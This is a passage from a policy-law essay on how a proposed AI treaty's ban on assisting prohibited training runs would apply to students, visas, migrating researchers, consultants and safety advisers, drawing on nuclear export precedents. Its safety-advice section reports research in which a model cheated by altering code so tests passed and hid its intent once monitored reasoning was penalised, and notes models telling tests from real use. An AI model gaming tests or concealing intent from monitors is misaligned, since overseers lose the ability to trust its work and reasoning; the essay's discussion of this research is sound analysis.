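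That makes the American crime stricter than the illustrative clause about results, because even the broad reading of the clause requires a significant contribution to a prohibited project. The crime is also a poor model for AI laboratories because Roth's contract identified which data were sensitive, whereas an engineer explaining to a new colleague why a training run failed has no such guidance.

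### Borders, visas and foreign ties

European Union law mainly controls technology that leaves the Union. Bromley and Maletta found in 2018 that the EU's dual-use regulation did not cover what a foreigner learned on a university course or in company training inside the EU, and that governments that wanted to control this had to pass their own laws. A new regulation in 2021 narrowed the gap by covering technical assistance to residents of non-EU countries who are visiting the Union, if the assistance may be used for weapons of mass destruction or certain military purposes.

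National practice varies considerably. German guidance gives supervising doctoral students as an example of technical assistance. Hungary applies its export controls to transfers to foreigners within Hungary. France requires security clearance for work or doctoral study in protected fields and restricted areas, regardless of nationality. Sweden relies on its consulates to watch for worrying residence applications.

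Britain vets many foreign postgraduates before they arrive. Under the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), they must obtain a certificate before they study subjects that could help a weapons programme. In May 2021 the government extended the scheme to researchers on work and visitor visas. The University of Nottingham's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* lists both weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional military technology among the concerns. Australians, Canadians, Americans and most EU citizens are exempt, according to Gherson's *What is ATAS and when is it applicable?*.

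According to FCDO's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, the scheme covers only employers who also hold a licence to sponsor foreign students. Most of these employers are universities. A foreign researcher may therefore need a certificate to join a university group that trains small models, but not to join a commercial laboratory that trains very large ones.

A visa officer assesses a person once, based on a research proposal, and cannot foresee everything the person will learn in four years. The deemed-export rule applies to each release of technology, but it relies on the employer to notice every one. Neither visa screening nor the deemed-export rule does much to address a person who has changed citizenship and still takes instructions from a former government.

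Until May 2022, Japan required no licence for teaching foreigners who worked for a Japanese organisation or had lived in the country for six months, because it treated them as residents. Now a transfer to a resident can need a licence if that person is under strong foreign influence, for example because they work under contract for a foreign government or company, draw a large part of their income from a foreign government, or act on its instructions. The test applies to Japanese citizens too. Under a similar American rule, foreign companies that hold American technology may screen their staff for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo, such as regular travel, business relationships or a salary from there.

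Australia has moved closer to the American rule. Since September 2024 its law has required a permit to supply listed military or dual-use technology to many foreigners inside Australia, and criminal penalties have applied since March 2025. Citizens of about 25 friendly countries are exempt, as is fundamental research. Australia made the change partly to secure easier defence trade with the United States and Britain under the AUKUS pact, which suggests that allies can press one another to restrict technology transfers to foreigners within their borders as well as exports of goods.

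### Bans on specialised teaching

In resolution 1737 of December 2006, the UN Security Council called on all states to be vigilant and to prevent the "specialised teaching or training" of Iranian nationals in disciplines that *would* contribute to Iran's sensitive nuclear work or to missiles able to carry nuclear weapons. Resolution 1874 of 2009 used the same wording for North Korea, but covered disciplines that *could* contribute.

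The distinction between "would" and "could" parallels the one between the ICRC's two versions of the knowledge test. Almost any course in physics or computing could contribute to a weapons programme, but far fewer courses would actually do so.

For North Korea, the Council later replaced the call with a binding decision in Resolution 2270 of March 2016, which covered advanced physics, advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences, nuclear engineering and several other fields. A second resolution that November added materials science and four branches of engineering. It also required states to suspend scientific cooperation with people officially sponsored by North Korea, apart from medical exchanges, unless the cooperation passed a review. The list does not name machine learning, but a doctoral course in it would be hard to exclude from "related computer sciences".

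These measures depend on a student's nationality and subject, so a government does not have to establish what a particular student intends. This makes the rule easy to apply, but it also puts a North Korean who wants to study cosmology for its own sake under the same ban as a missile engineer.

Universities applied the rules unevenly. The International School for Advanced Studies in Trieste had North Korean doctoral students change subject after the 2016 resolution. A UN-affiliated centre for space science in India had trained North Koreans for years, and the UN experts who monitor the sanctions objected that some of the courses were directly relevant to launching rockets. Other institutions went beyond what the law required. In February 2015 the University of Massachusetts Amherst, citing American sanctions law, stopped admitting Iranians to several graduate programmes in science and engineering.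 It dropped the policy within weeks after protests.

Joint papers give some idea of what research got past the restrictions. Joshua Pollack and Scott LaFoy of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reported in 2018 that at least 100 articles by North Korean and foreign co-authors had identifiable significance for weapons of mass destruction, other military purposes or dual-use technology. Most of the collaboration was with Chinese institutions. Hyuk Kim reported on the website 38 North in 2024 that North Korean scientists were working on AI, partly with colleagues abroad, on subjects from reactor safety to war games.

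The published papers show that a decade of increasingly strict rules did not stop ordinary academic collaboration with North Korean researchers, at least where the host government had little interest in stopping it. Papers are easy to count because both sides chose to publish them, but they leave out any cooperation that nobody wrote up. They also don't show whether the North Korean authors learned anything that reached a weapons laboratory.

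The ban on teaching Iranians under Security Council resolution 1737 lapsed in January 2016 as part of the nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of serious breaches and began the procedure for restoring the old sanctions. The Council did not vote to keep the sanctions lifted, and the three countries hold that resolution 1737, including the teaching ban, came back into force on 28 September 2025. Iran, Russia and China rejected the procedure as invalid. Universities in Germany and Russia therefore work under governments that disagree about whether the ban applies. An AI treaty with a similar procedure for restoring obligations could split its members in the same way.

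### The Dutch ruling

The Netherlands applied resolution 1737 more strictly than most countries. In 2008 it barred Iranian nationals from certain nuclear sites and from specialised courses in nuclear technology, unless the government granted an exemption. Iranian students and academics sued. They won in the District Court in The Hague in 2010 and again on appeal, and in December 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court dismissed the state's final appeal.

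The Dutch courts found that the state had treated people differently because of their nationality without justification. The resolution did not justify this treatment, because it called on states to prevent certain teaching but let them choose how, for instance by assessing each applicant. Bromley and Maletta conclude more broadly from the judgments that screening by nationality is discriminatory unless an international legal obligation requires it. Dutch universities may refuse a student who has a plausible link to North Korea's nuclear programme, but they may not apply the same nationality test to countries that raise concern without being subject to such an obligation.

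The illustrative clause would probably not meet that standard. It bans assistance without mentioning nationality, so a government that excluded all researchers from a rival country would be choosing a crude method, much as the Dutch government did. A court might accept individual screening more readily, but the clause would then require evidence about each person, which takes time to gather and which officials often lack.

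### Where AI researchers come from and where they go

Any such restriction would fall on a field that depends on migrants. MacroPolo, an American think tank, tracked researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In its latest count, published in 2024, 47 per cent of the top tier, roughly the best fifth, had taken their first degree in China and 18 per cent in the United States. Even at American institutions, slightly more of them had graduated from Chinese universities (38 per cent) than from American ones (37 per cent). MacroPolo used the country of the first degree as a reasonable but inexact stand-in for nationality.

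Most Chinese researchers who come to the United States stay. In December 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still there. But those who leave can be important. Wu Yonghui left Google for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, in early 2025, and Yao Shunyu, formerly at OpenAI, became chief AI scientist at Tencent that December.

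China also depends less than it once did on researchers who return from abroad. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University examined the careers of about 200 DeepSeek researchers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. A ban on foreign students in 2015 would not have affected most of the DeepSeek researchers.

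The number of AI researchers moving to the United States seems to be falling sharply in any case. Stanford's *AI Index* for 2026 reported that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there had fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year. Such counts usually rely on online profiles and publication records, which are slow to reflect moves, so the latest drop may be exaggerated. A decline is consistent with what governments have been doing.

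### Limits on movement since 2025

In May 2025 Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, announced that his department would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields or with links to the Communist Party. In August President Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. A 2020 order barring Chinese graduate students with ties to institutions that support the Chinese military remained in place through both announcements. In June 2025 the administration also suspended the entry of most Iranians.

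A US proclamation in September 2025 required employers to pay $100,000 with each new H-1B petition for a skilled worker abroad, initially for a year. Its stated aim was to protect American jobs, and it applied to Indian and French researchers as much as to Chinese ones. The fee is poorly targeted as a way to keep AI know-how from rivals, but it may still do so on a small scale, because researchers it keeps out of the country cannot learn from working there.

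China's restrictions instead concern its own researchers' travel abroad. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Reports soon followed that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. China has also tried to attract foreign talent, opening a new visa for young foreign scientists and engineers in October 2025.

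In its clearest decision, China blocked the sale of a whole company. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Its Chinese founders built the company in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it, reportedly for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry began examining whether the deal complied with Chinese laws on technology exports and foreign investment, and in March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving the country. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it.

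China thus treated engineers who had already moved abroad as technology that it could still refuse to export. The order can return money and shares, but it cannot remove what Meta's staff and the Manus engineers had already learned from each other.

### Three people under the clause

Suppose that a public university and a government laboratory, whose acts count as the state's own, teach and employ three people.

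The first is a foreign undergraduate on a four-year computer science degree, who learns how neural networks work and trains small ones on a few chips. Even if her government is known to want a prohibited model, her degree is lawful on either reading, because the link between a general education and a particular training run is remote, and thousands of textbooks and free courses offer the same material. The disputed statistics on nuclear cooperation do not support a stricter answer. The answer would change if her government sent its project team to the university for a special course on very large training runs.

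The doctoral student who left a frontier laboratory for a national AI programme is a harder case. What she learned from watching large training runs may well contribute significantly to a prohibited one. But the state did not breach the clause on the broad reading, because nobody at the laboratory knew the programme's plans while she was there, and finding out afterwards does not make lawful teaching a breach.

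Suppose that in her second year the laboratory learns that her scholarship obliges her to join a prohibited project when she returns home. On the broad reading, keeping her on the large runs would probably be a breach from that day. The laboratory could probably end the breach by moving her to unrelated work, without sending her home. On the narrow reading, it could carry on as before unless it kept her there to help the project. If two allied governments had arranged the placement so that the project's future engineers could practise, the placement would be a breach on both readings.

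The third person is a senior engineer who resigns after five years at the laboratory to join a foreign rival that plans a prohibited run. The laboratory trained her for its own purposes, and she alone decided to leave. Her government did not assist the rival by letting her go, unless omissions count as assistance and the government knew of the planned run and had a duty to act. Such a duty is hard to find, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone's freedom to leave any country, though it allows restrictions necessary for national security.

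If a departing researcher copies files, the authorities can act under trade secret law. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets after he had copied documents on the company's AI chips and supercomputing systems while working with companies in China. If the researcher takes only her judgement, there is little to enforce. California, where many of the frontier laboratories are, does not allow most employers to stop staff from joining a competitor.

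To prevent all such departures, a state would have to restrict its own residents, as China reportedly does with travel. The clause does not require that on either reading, and a democratic government that tried it would take on a much heavier burden than it accepted under the treaty.

### The price of exclusion

The security case for monitoring people is stronger than for monitoring papers, because a trained engineer can answer questions, adapt to new equipment and notice mistakes. If a treaty makes very large training runs rare, few people will have experience with them. Khan's years at URENCO show how much damage one well-placed employee can do, though they are a single case.

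Qian Xuesen's career supports both sides of the debate over training and employing foreign researchers. Qian, a Chinese rocket scientist, helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950, amid accusations that he was a Communist, the American government withdrew his security clearance and then kept him in the country for five years. It let him go to China in 1955, and he later led its missile programme. Anyone who fears the transfer of skill can point to that programme. But he had wanted to stay in the United States before the accusations, and the government's suspicion is the most likely reason that his skill ended up in China.

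The China Initiative, which the US Justice Department ran from 2018 to 2022, had a milder version of the same effect. It was set up to pursue economic espionage, but it also charged many academics over undisclosed foreign ties. One of them, Anming Hu, taught at Roth's old university, and a judge acquitted him in 2021. Yu Xie and colleagues reported in 2023 that departures of China-born scientists from the United States had risen by about 75 per cent after the initiative began, with most going to China. In their survey of scientists of Chinese descent, 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. China was also raising its research budgets over the same years, and the pandemic disrupted people's plans, so the initiative can explain only part of the rise.

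Excluding researchers by nationality also fails to achieve its own purpose. It misses citizens paid by a rival, whom Japan's test would catch, and it rejects the far larger number of foreigners who would have stayed. If 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers remain in the United States for six years, a rule that kept all 100 out would have deprived American laboratories of 87 researchers in order to deny rivals at most 13. Those 13 might include someone enormously important, but officials cannot identify them from a passport, and the people they turn away do not stop doing research.

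That arithmetic does not apply to every job. Perhaps a few hundred people have hands-on responsibility for the largest training runs, and governments already clear people individually for comparable posts in nuclear enrichment. Checking those people, whatever their nationality, for contracts, money and instructions from a prohibited project would cover the knowledge that the broad reading is meant to protect, while leaving nearly all students and most researchers alone. France's protected areas work roughly like this. The weak point is that private companies would have to let the state vet their most valuable staff, some of whom would rather leave.

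## Consulting for foreign developers, including help with safety

An engineer can also help a foreign rival without leaving her job. She can join its calls in the evening, look at its training logs and tell its staff what to change. Most people would readily call this assistance, because the client hired her to make a particular project work. They might hesitate to say the same of a published paper, which has thousands of unknown readers, or a university course, whose students may do almost anything with what they learn.

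When a consultant helps a foreign developer fix a training run over a call, most of the ICRC's questions about whether conduct is assistance can be answered. The advice can help, and it has a causal link to an identifiable run. Its contribution is often visible, because the run kept collapsing before the call and was stable after it. The consultant can also find out how large the run is. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation at six operations per parameter (each adjustable number in the model) for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. The logs usually show the number of parameters and the number of tokens. If a model has a trillion active parameters and its developer plans to train it on 20 trillion tokens, the run will take about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If the treaty's limit is 10^26, the consultant can work out within a minute that the run is prohibited.

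In a statement to a conference of the treaty's parties, the United States urged supplier countries to "verify the intent of each of their potential clients" so that they did not risk violating Article I (Ford 2005, *NPT Article IV*). The ICRC's test is less demanding because it depends on what a state knew, not on what it should have checked. But a government that sent an expert to a foreign project without asking about the project's purpose would find it hard to claim ignorance.

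The broad and narrow readings of the illustrative clause also differ less for consulting than for electricity. A power company can be indifferent to what its customer makes, but a consultant adapts her advice to the project, and her client pays her to make it succeed. Even if she cares only about the fee, she intends the run to work. If she were a government scientist on an official assignment, fixing a run she knew to be prohibited would be a breach on both readings.

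Most consultants work for themselves or for companies. Their governments' part lies in permitting or forbidding the work.

### American permission for nuclear advice

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 bars people from taking part, directly or indirectly, in producing "special nuclear material" (plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium) abroad without the government's authorisation. Ordinary power reactors produce plutonium as they run, so the ban extends to civil reactor work. Part 810 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations implements the ban.

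The Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015), the last full revision of Part 810, defines assistance using the Nuclear Suppliers Group's examples, including training, working knowledge and consulting services, and adds "any other assistance as determined by the Secretary". The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wanted the department to delete this clause because it was vague and open-ended. The department kept it, explaining that no list could cover every way of helping and that people might otherwise evade the rule by renaming their activities. The NPT's phrase "in any way" serves a similar purpose, but under Part 810 a company can at least ask an official whether it needs permission.

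| Treatment under Part 810 | Help covered |
|---|---|
| The Secretary of Energy must approve each case | Covered help to a country not on the approved list, such as China or Russia; help to any country with enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water or plutonium fuel; any transfer of sensitive nuclear technology |
| The Secretary has approved the whole category, subject to conditions such as reports or advance notice | Most reactor work for countries on the list; foreign employees with clearance to work unescorted at American nuclear plants; some emergency and safety help |
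| Exempt | Public information, the results of fundamental research, uranium mining and milling, most work on fusion reactors |

When a case needs individual approval, the Secretary weighs the factors in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Grant of specific authorization*. They include the recipient's compliance with the NPT, the significance of the help relative to what the country can already do, and whether it could get comparable help elsewhere. The significance factor resembles the ICRC's requirement of a significant contribution, but the ICRC does not accept availability elsewhere as an excuse. A licensing official can reasonably consider whether a refusal would achieve anything, but if a treaty allowed that argument, every supplier could justify its help by saying that others would provide it.

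The government has recently made it easier to help more countries. The Department of Energy (2025) approved exports of nuclear technology and assistance to the Philippines and Singapore. In April 2026 the Secretary added Thailand, bringing the list of approved destinations to 51 (Department of Energy, 2026). Companies that work with these countries must still report what they do.

### The prosecution of Allen Ho

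Szuhsiung "Allen" Ho was a nuclear engineer and American citizen who ran a consulting company from his home in Delaware. He also worked for China General Nuclear Power, a state-owned company that builds and operates reactors. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer Sentenced to 24 Months in Prison*, he recruited experts from the American nuclear industry between 1997 and 2016, arranged their contracts and helped organise their travel to China and their pay. They advised the company on small reactors, fuel assemblies, instruments that measure conditions inside a reactor core, and checking reactor software.

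The indictment is summarised in the Department of Justice's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer, China General Nuclear Power Company and Energy Technology International*. In it, prosecutors quoted a 2009 recruiting message in which Ho told experts that "China has the budget to spend" and that he wanted China to be able to design and make its own instruments after the project. Ho pleaded guilty in January 2017 to conspiring to help produce special nuclear material abroad without authorisation. In August a judge sentenced him to two years in prison and fined him $20,000. One of the experts, a risk-assessment manager at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, had also pleaded guilty.

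CNN (2017) called the case a rare prosecution of its kind. The prosecution was based on the time and money that the advice saved the Chinese company. The International Business Times' *Taiwanese-American engineer jailed for 2 years after leaking nuclear secrets to China* reported that Ho insisted he had not been trying to help China make nuclear weapons. Part 810 does not require that aim. Prosecutors had alleged that he intended to secure an advantage for China, which carries a possible life sentence, but an advantage in building power stations would be enough to support that charge. The government can also impose civil penalties for export-control violations without proving any intent, according to Steptoe's *Critical US Export Controls For Civil Nuclear Power Projects*.

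Article I of the NPT would not have barred the American government from doing what Ho did, because China is a nuclear-weapon state and the reactors were civil. Even a clause against helping anyone make nuclear weapons would have barred it, on either reading, only if the government knew that the work was also supporting a warhead programme. National rules like Part 810 therefore cover much more than the treaty duty they support, so officials can stop doubtful help before anyone can prove its purpose.

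The result changes if the treaty bans the reactors themselves, as an AI treaty would ban large training runs. A government that recruited experts to make a banned reactor work would breach the clause on both readings, even if the official who hired them explained no physics. Similarly, a recruiter for an AI project who cannot code might contribute more to a prohibited training run than any single engineer, by finding the few people who have done one before.

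Public institutions also give this kind of help. *Catalogue of Case Studies on Intangible Technology Transfers* (Scott, Peel and colleagues, 2020) includes Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, which provided controlled know-how to Brazil's nuclear submarine project. The catalogue groups it with cases in which an institution or researcher was reluctant or failed to apply for a licence.

### Americans in Chinese chip plants

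Part 810 controls a field of technology, while another American rule restricts "US persons" wherever they work. For years the United States had barred them from supporting foreign work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and in March 2021 it defined "support", according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Don't Forget Expansion Under US Export Controls of Restrictions on US Persons*. The definition included performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows "may assist or benefit" the weapons work. This standard is much easier to meet than the ICRC's, which requires the helper to know that its conduct *would* assist.

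In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the idea to civil industry by requiring US persons to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips at plants in China. The rule defined support as shipping, transmitting or transferring items to such a plant, facilitating any of those acts, or servicing the items. It applied even if the items were not American, so an American engineer at a Dutch company could need a licence to repair a Dutch machine in Wuhan, while a Dutch colleague doing the same repair did not.

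Arnold & Porter's *BIS Publishes FAQs for Export Controls* (2022) defines a US person as a citizen or permanent resident anywhere in the world, a company organised under American law, including its foreign branches, or anyone physically in the United States. Morgan Lewis' *Sweeping US Export Controls on Semiconductor, Supercomputer Manufacturing in China* (2022) called the restrictions "extremely broad and vague". They could apply to someone who handled no American technology and did not know that the plant fell under the rule. HSF Kramer's *BIS Releases FAQs on the Interim Advanced Computing Rule* (2022) reports that the bureau confirmed this and told US persons to check public information, market data and customers' statements. The American rule was therefore stricter about knowledge than even the broad reading of the illustrative clause.

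Companies reacted within days. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The American equipment makers KLA and Lam Research withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory, a leading Chinese memory-chip maker. Yangtze Memory reportedly asked its own American employees in core technical posts to leave. The *Wall Street Journal* counted 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Some people could choose between their job and their American citizenship. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, had been an American citizen, but in 2025 the company listed him as Chinese.

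On 28 October the bureau narrowed the rule in a published FAQ. According to JD Supra's *Just the Facts*, the rule did not cover clerical work, such as preparing shipping papers, or development and production work "not directly related" to providing or servicing specific items for the advanced plants. In 2023 the bureau also exempted Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries. The ASML engineer could then go back to work under his employer's licences, but an American at a Chinese company remained restricted.

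After the first change, the rule seems not to have covered an American who advised a Chinese plant on its manufacturing process without supplying or servicing equipment, unless she also passed on controlled technology. The bureau began with a ban on support and ended mostly with a ban on supplying and repairing machines. Officials can identify machines and service contracts far more easily than they can judge advice given in conversation.

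Servicing equipment is closer to selling electricity. A state-owned company might maintain a chip plant's machines as it would any customer's. If the treaty banned advanced chips, this work would be lawful under the narrow reading, but a breach under the broad reading once the government knew the plant made them. If the company's engineers adjusted the machines specially to produce the banned chips, the work would be a breach under both readings.

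The 2021 definition of support already applies to some AI work. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that US persons may need a licence for any service they know may help train an AI model for a Chinese company, if they also know the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. That guidance does not require a licence for advice on a civilian model, however large. The bureau's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) had proposed also covering support for ordinary military users and intelligence agencies.

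### The European definition

The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation defines technical assistance as any technical support related to repair, development, manufacture, assembly, testing or maintenance, "or any other technical service". It can be instruction, advice, training or consulting, including by telephone. An engineer advising a foreign developer on a call fits this definition at least as well as the American ones.

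The EU imposes far fewer duties on people whose help meets the definition, however. An adviser needs a licence only if the help relates to a listed dual-use item and the authorities have told him that the item may be for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or for certain illegally exported arms. An adviser who already knows of such a use must report it, and the authorities then decide whether he needs a licence. The rule applies to people who give help from the EU or who live or have their business there, whatever their nationality. A German who has settled in Shanghai and advises a chip plant may therefore be outside the EU rule, while an American doing the same work would need legal advice about the US rules.

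One advantage of the European approach for an AI treaty is that a person does not carry the duty for life because of their nationality. But it controls only advice connected to a listed item, and large general-purpose models are not on the list, so most AI advice would be uncontrolled. A state that used the EU definition to carry out the illustrative clause would have to replace the list with the treaty's own limit on training.

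### Help that consists of saying no

An adviser can assist a project without explaining how to do anything. In 1989 the political scientist Richard Ullman reported in *Foreign Policy* that American scientists had secretly helped France to improve its nuclear warheads and missiles from the early 1970s. American law restricted what they could disclose about their own designs, so, according to Ullman, French designers described their plans and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. Participants called this "negative guidance". Ullman relied mainly on interviews with unnamed officials, but American documents released later support the outline of his account.

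The technique works because building and testing a design that fails is expensive. Suppose a designer has eight equally plausible designs, only one of which will work, and must build and test them one at a time. She will need more than four tests on average to find it. If an expert answers her yes-or-no questions, she can identify it with three, each ruling out half of the remaining designs, and she never has to build the other seven. The expert has given her only three yes-or-no answers, which would look meaningless to anyone else.

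An AI developer may face the same choice when a training run keeps failing. If there are eight possible explanations and each takes a week to test on thousands of chips, an experienced outsider who can rule most of them out may save a month of computing. She can do this without revealing her own company's methods. If she only says which explanations are wrong, it hardly makes sense to ask whether that information is "required" for a listed item, though an official could still call her help consulting.

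France was a nuclear-weapon state, so Article I did not forbid the American help. The illustrative clause covers every recipient and would forbid the help on both readings, because the Americans knew what the French were building and meant to improve it. They thought a stronger French force would serve the Western alliance. An adviser who gave negative guidance for a prohibited training run would be in the same position, even though she handed nothing over.

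### Locks for Pakistan's warheads

Helping someone build a better weapon is different from helping him keep others from setting it off. A permissive action link prevents a nuclear weapon from detonating unless someone enters the right code. American engineers developed these locks so that a thief or a rogue officer could not use a captured bomb.

The United States considered sharing the technology with Pakistan after its first nuclear tests in 1998, and again after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007) quotes the *New York Times* report that disclosed the debate. Many of the government's nuclear experts wanted to offer the locks because they thought Pakistan's arsenal was among the most vulnerable to terrorists. Officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that the transfer would violate both the NPT and American law. Others worried that it would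 teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. The Pakistanis suspected that the locks might contain a secret "kill switch". The administration decided against sharing them.

The prohibition is less obvious from the text of Article I. Pakistan counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state because it first tested a weapon long after 1967, so the United States may not assist it to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons "or control over such weapons". A lock fitted to a finished warhead does not help manufacture it, and its purpose is to make the weapon harder to use. The lock arguably gives Pakistan's leaders more "control" over their own weapons, but the drafters were concerned with states gaining control of weapons they did not have, such as American bombs stationed abroad.

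The stronger argument for the officials' view is that American engineers might need to see how Pakistan's warheads work and suggest changes, which Pakistan could use in its next warheads. An effective lock has to work with the warhead's firing system, or a thief could wire around it. Officials might also have feared that secure warheads would be easier to deploy ready for use. That would be a policy reason against helping, but it does not show that the lock helps Pakistan acquire more warheads.

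On the broad reading, supplying a self-contained lock that Pakistan could fit without advice on the warhead would probably be lawful, because it would contribute little to manufacture. Months of joint work on firing circuits would probably be a breach. On the narrow reading, both would be lawful, because the helper wants to prevent a theft or an unauthorised launch and does not want Pakistan to have more weapons. The officials' reported ruling is therefore closer to the broad reading.

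Their objection did not stop all help with security. The same newspaper reported that the United States had spent almost $100 million on equipment and training to protect Pakistan's arsenal, including fences and night-vision goggles. In 2009 Pakistan's former president Pervez Musharraf told a journalist that his country had given American experts "insight into the command and control" of the arsenal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons*. Help with guards and fences has no real connection with building warheads, so it is lawful under Article I on either reading. The question is harder under a treaty that also bans help with *possessing* weapons, as the 2017 nuclear ban does, because a state that guards another state's stockpile arguably helps that state keep it.

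The United States had helped France and Russia, both nuclear-weapon states, with nuclear security. But it refused to share the locks with China in the early 1990s because it feared revealing too much about American weapons, although Article I would not have prohibited this either. A treaty exception for safety would not have removed that fear, and AI companies would have a similar fear about revealing their training methods. Lewis recalls a 1999 article in which a friend proposed declassifying basic information about the locks. Publishing it would have helped Pakistan without American engineers seeing its warheads.

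### Advising a foreign developer on safety

Suppose a party to the AI treaty learns that a foreign developer is preparing a prohibited run. The developer's computer security is poor, and its tests for dangerous behaviour are crude. The party could send specialists to advise on security, evaluation (testing what a model can and will do) or alignment (making a model reliably pursue the aims its developers intend).

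The argument for sending safety consultants is that a badly controlled model endangers everybody, and a party that cannot stop a training run can at least make a theft or an accident less likely. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, against 8 per cent for American models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, warned that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A developer who does not know how to check for this may release a dangerous model because it passed every test.

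*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which grew out of a conference that included Chinese and American researchers, identified areas where competitors would gain from cooperating. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, asked whether cooperation in each area might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. They judged shared protocols and methods for verifying claims about AI systems to be among the more suitable areas.

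The opposing argument is that safety advice may be what the project lacks. A developer may delay a training run because it cannot trust the result, or because its government fears that spies will steal the model. Specialists who solve either problem remove a reason for delay. Safety and capability also overlap. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many tests meant to measure safety rose with models' general ability, so a method that improves such a score may simply make the model more capable.

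Each argument is correct about some advice. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that learned to cheat while training on programming tasks. Instead of solving a task, it sometimes altered the code so that the tests would pass. A second model caught much of the cheating by reading the first model's written reasoning. When the researchers penalised the first model for thinking about cheating, it kept cheating but often hid its intention.

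An adviser could give the foreign developer two different pieces of safety advice. She could explain how to close the loopholes, which would also help with training, because the model would have to learn to program properly and the same computing budget would produce a more capable system. Or she could advise the developer not to penalise the model's written reasoning. That advice would add little capability, and staff could still see what the model was planning.

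The following results assume that a government sends the adviser and knows that the run is prohibited.

| Advice | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| How to stop the run from collapsing | Breach | Breach |
| How to close the loopholes through which the model cheats | Probable breach | Lawful if the aim is only to prevent dangerous behaviour |
| Not to penalise the model's written reasoning | Probably lawful: little contribution to the run | Lawful |
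| How to test the finished model for dangerous abilities | Lawful, unless the developer will use the results to train it further | Lawful |
| How to protect the finished model from theft | Lawful, unless the developer would not start the run without it | Lawful |

The narrow reading allows nearly all safety help because it depends on the adviser's aim. That reliance on aim is also its main weakness, because a government that wanted an ally's run to succeed could call its engineers a safety team, and outsiders would have to prove what it intended. The broad reading depends on what the advice does for the run, which an outside expert can at least examine. Its drawback is that a government may have to withhold fixes for flaws in a dangerous project that goes ahead anyway.

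If a government promises security help before the developer has decided whether to start the run, it may be encouraging or inducing the run, even if it never provides the help. An offer that takes effect only if the developer cancels the run would avoid this problem. Helping a developer shut down a project, or secure its existing models during the shutdown, does not make prohibited development easier.

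Under *Generally authorized activities* in the US Code of Federal Regulations, Americans may give operational safety advice to existing civil reactors under international safeguards, even in countries off the approved list, if the Department of Energy approves within 45 days of receiving notice. In a radiological emergency that nobody else can deal with, they need only give advance notice and wait up to 48 hours for an objection. The authorization for safety advice does not cover reactors still being designed. During the 2015 revision of the rules, industry groups argued that safety matters most at the design stage, but the Department replied that information given during design and construction carries a much higher proliferation risk. It also refused to count improvements in a reactor's design or efficiency as safety. It agreed to count assessments of how likely an existing plant is to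 have an accident, after a consulting firm pointed out that they do not teach the operator to run the plant more efficiently.

The distinction carries over to AI only in part. Testing a finished model resembles inspecting an existing reactor, and advising on how to train the next one resembles helping with a new design. But a reactor stays much the same after it opens, while developers often keep training a model after its release and use the failures that testers find as training examples. An adviser could limit this by reporting only whether the model passed and keeping the test questions and failed answers to herself.

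Some evaluations do not require a client. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests that each had run on the other's released models, without exchanging training methods. A government can do the same with a foreign model that it can download or use online, as the American centre did with DeepSeek's, and publish what it finds. The foreign developer then learns about the model's weaknesses from the published results, as the public does. If a government instead advises the developer privately during a prohibited run, it should expect other parties to treat that advice as assistance unless the treaty makes an exception.

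## Renting compute to foreign developers

A cloud company can help a foreign developer by renting out chips, even if it gives no advice. Export controls are easy to apply to the sale of a chip, because the seller ships a listed item that customs officers can detain. Renting out the same chip involves shipping no goods and revealing no technology, so governments have often treated it as a service outside export control.

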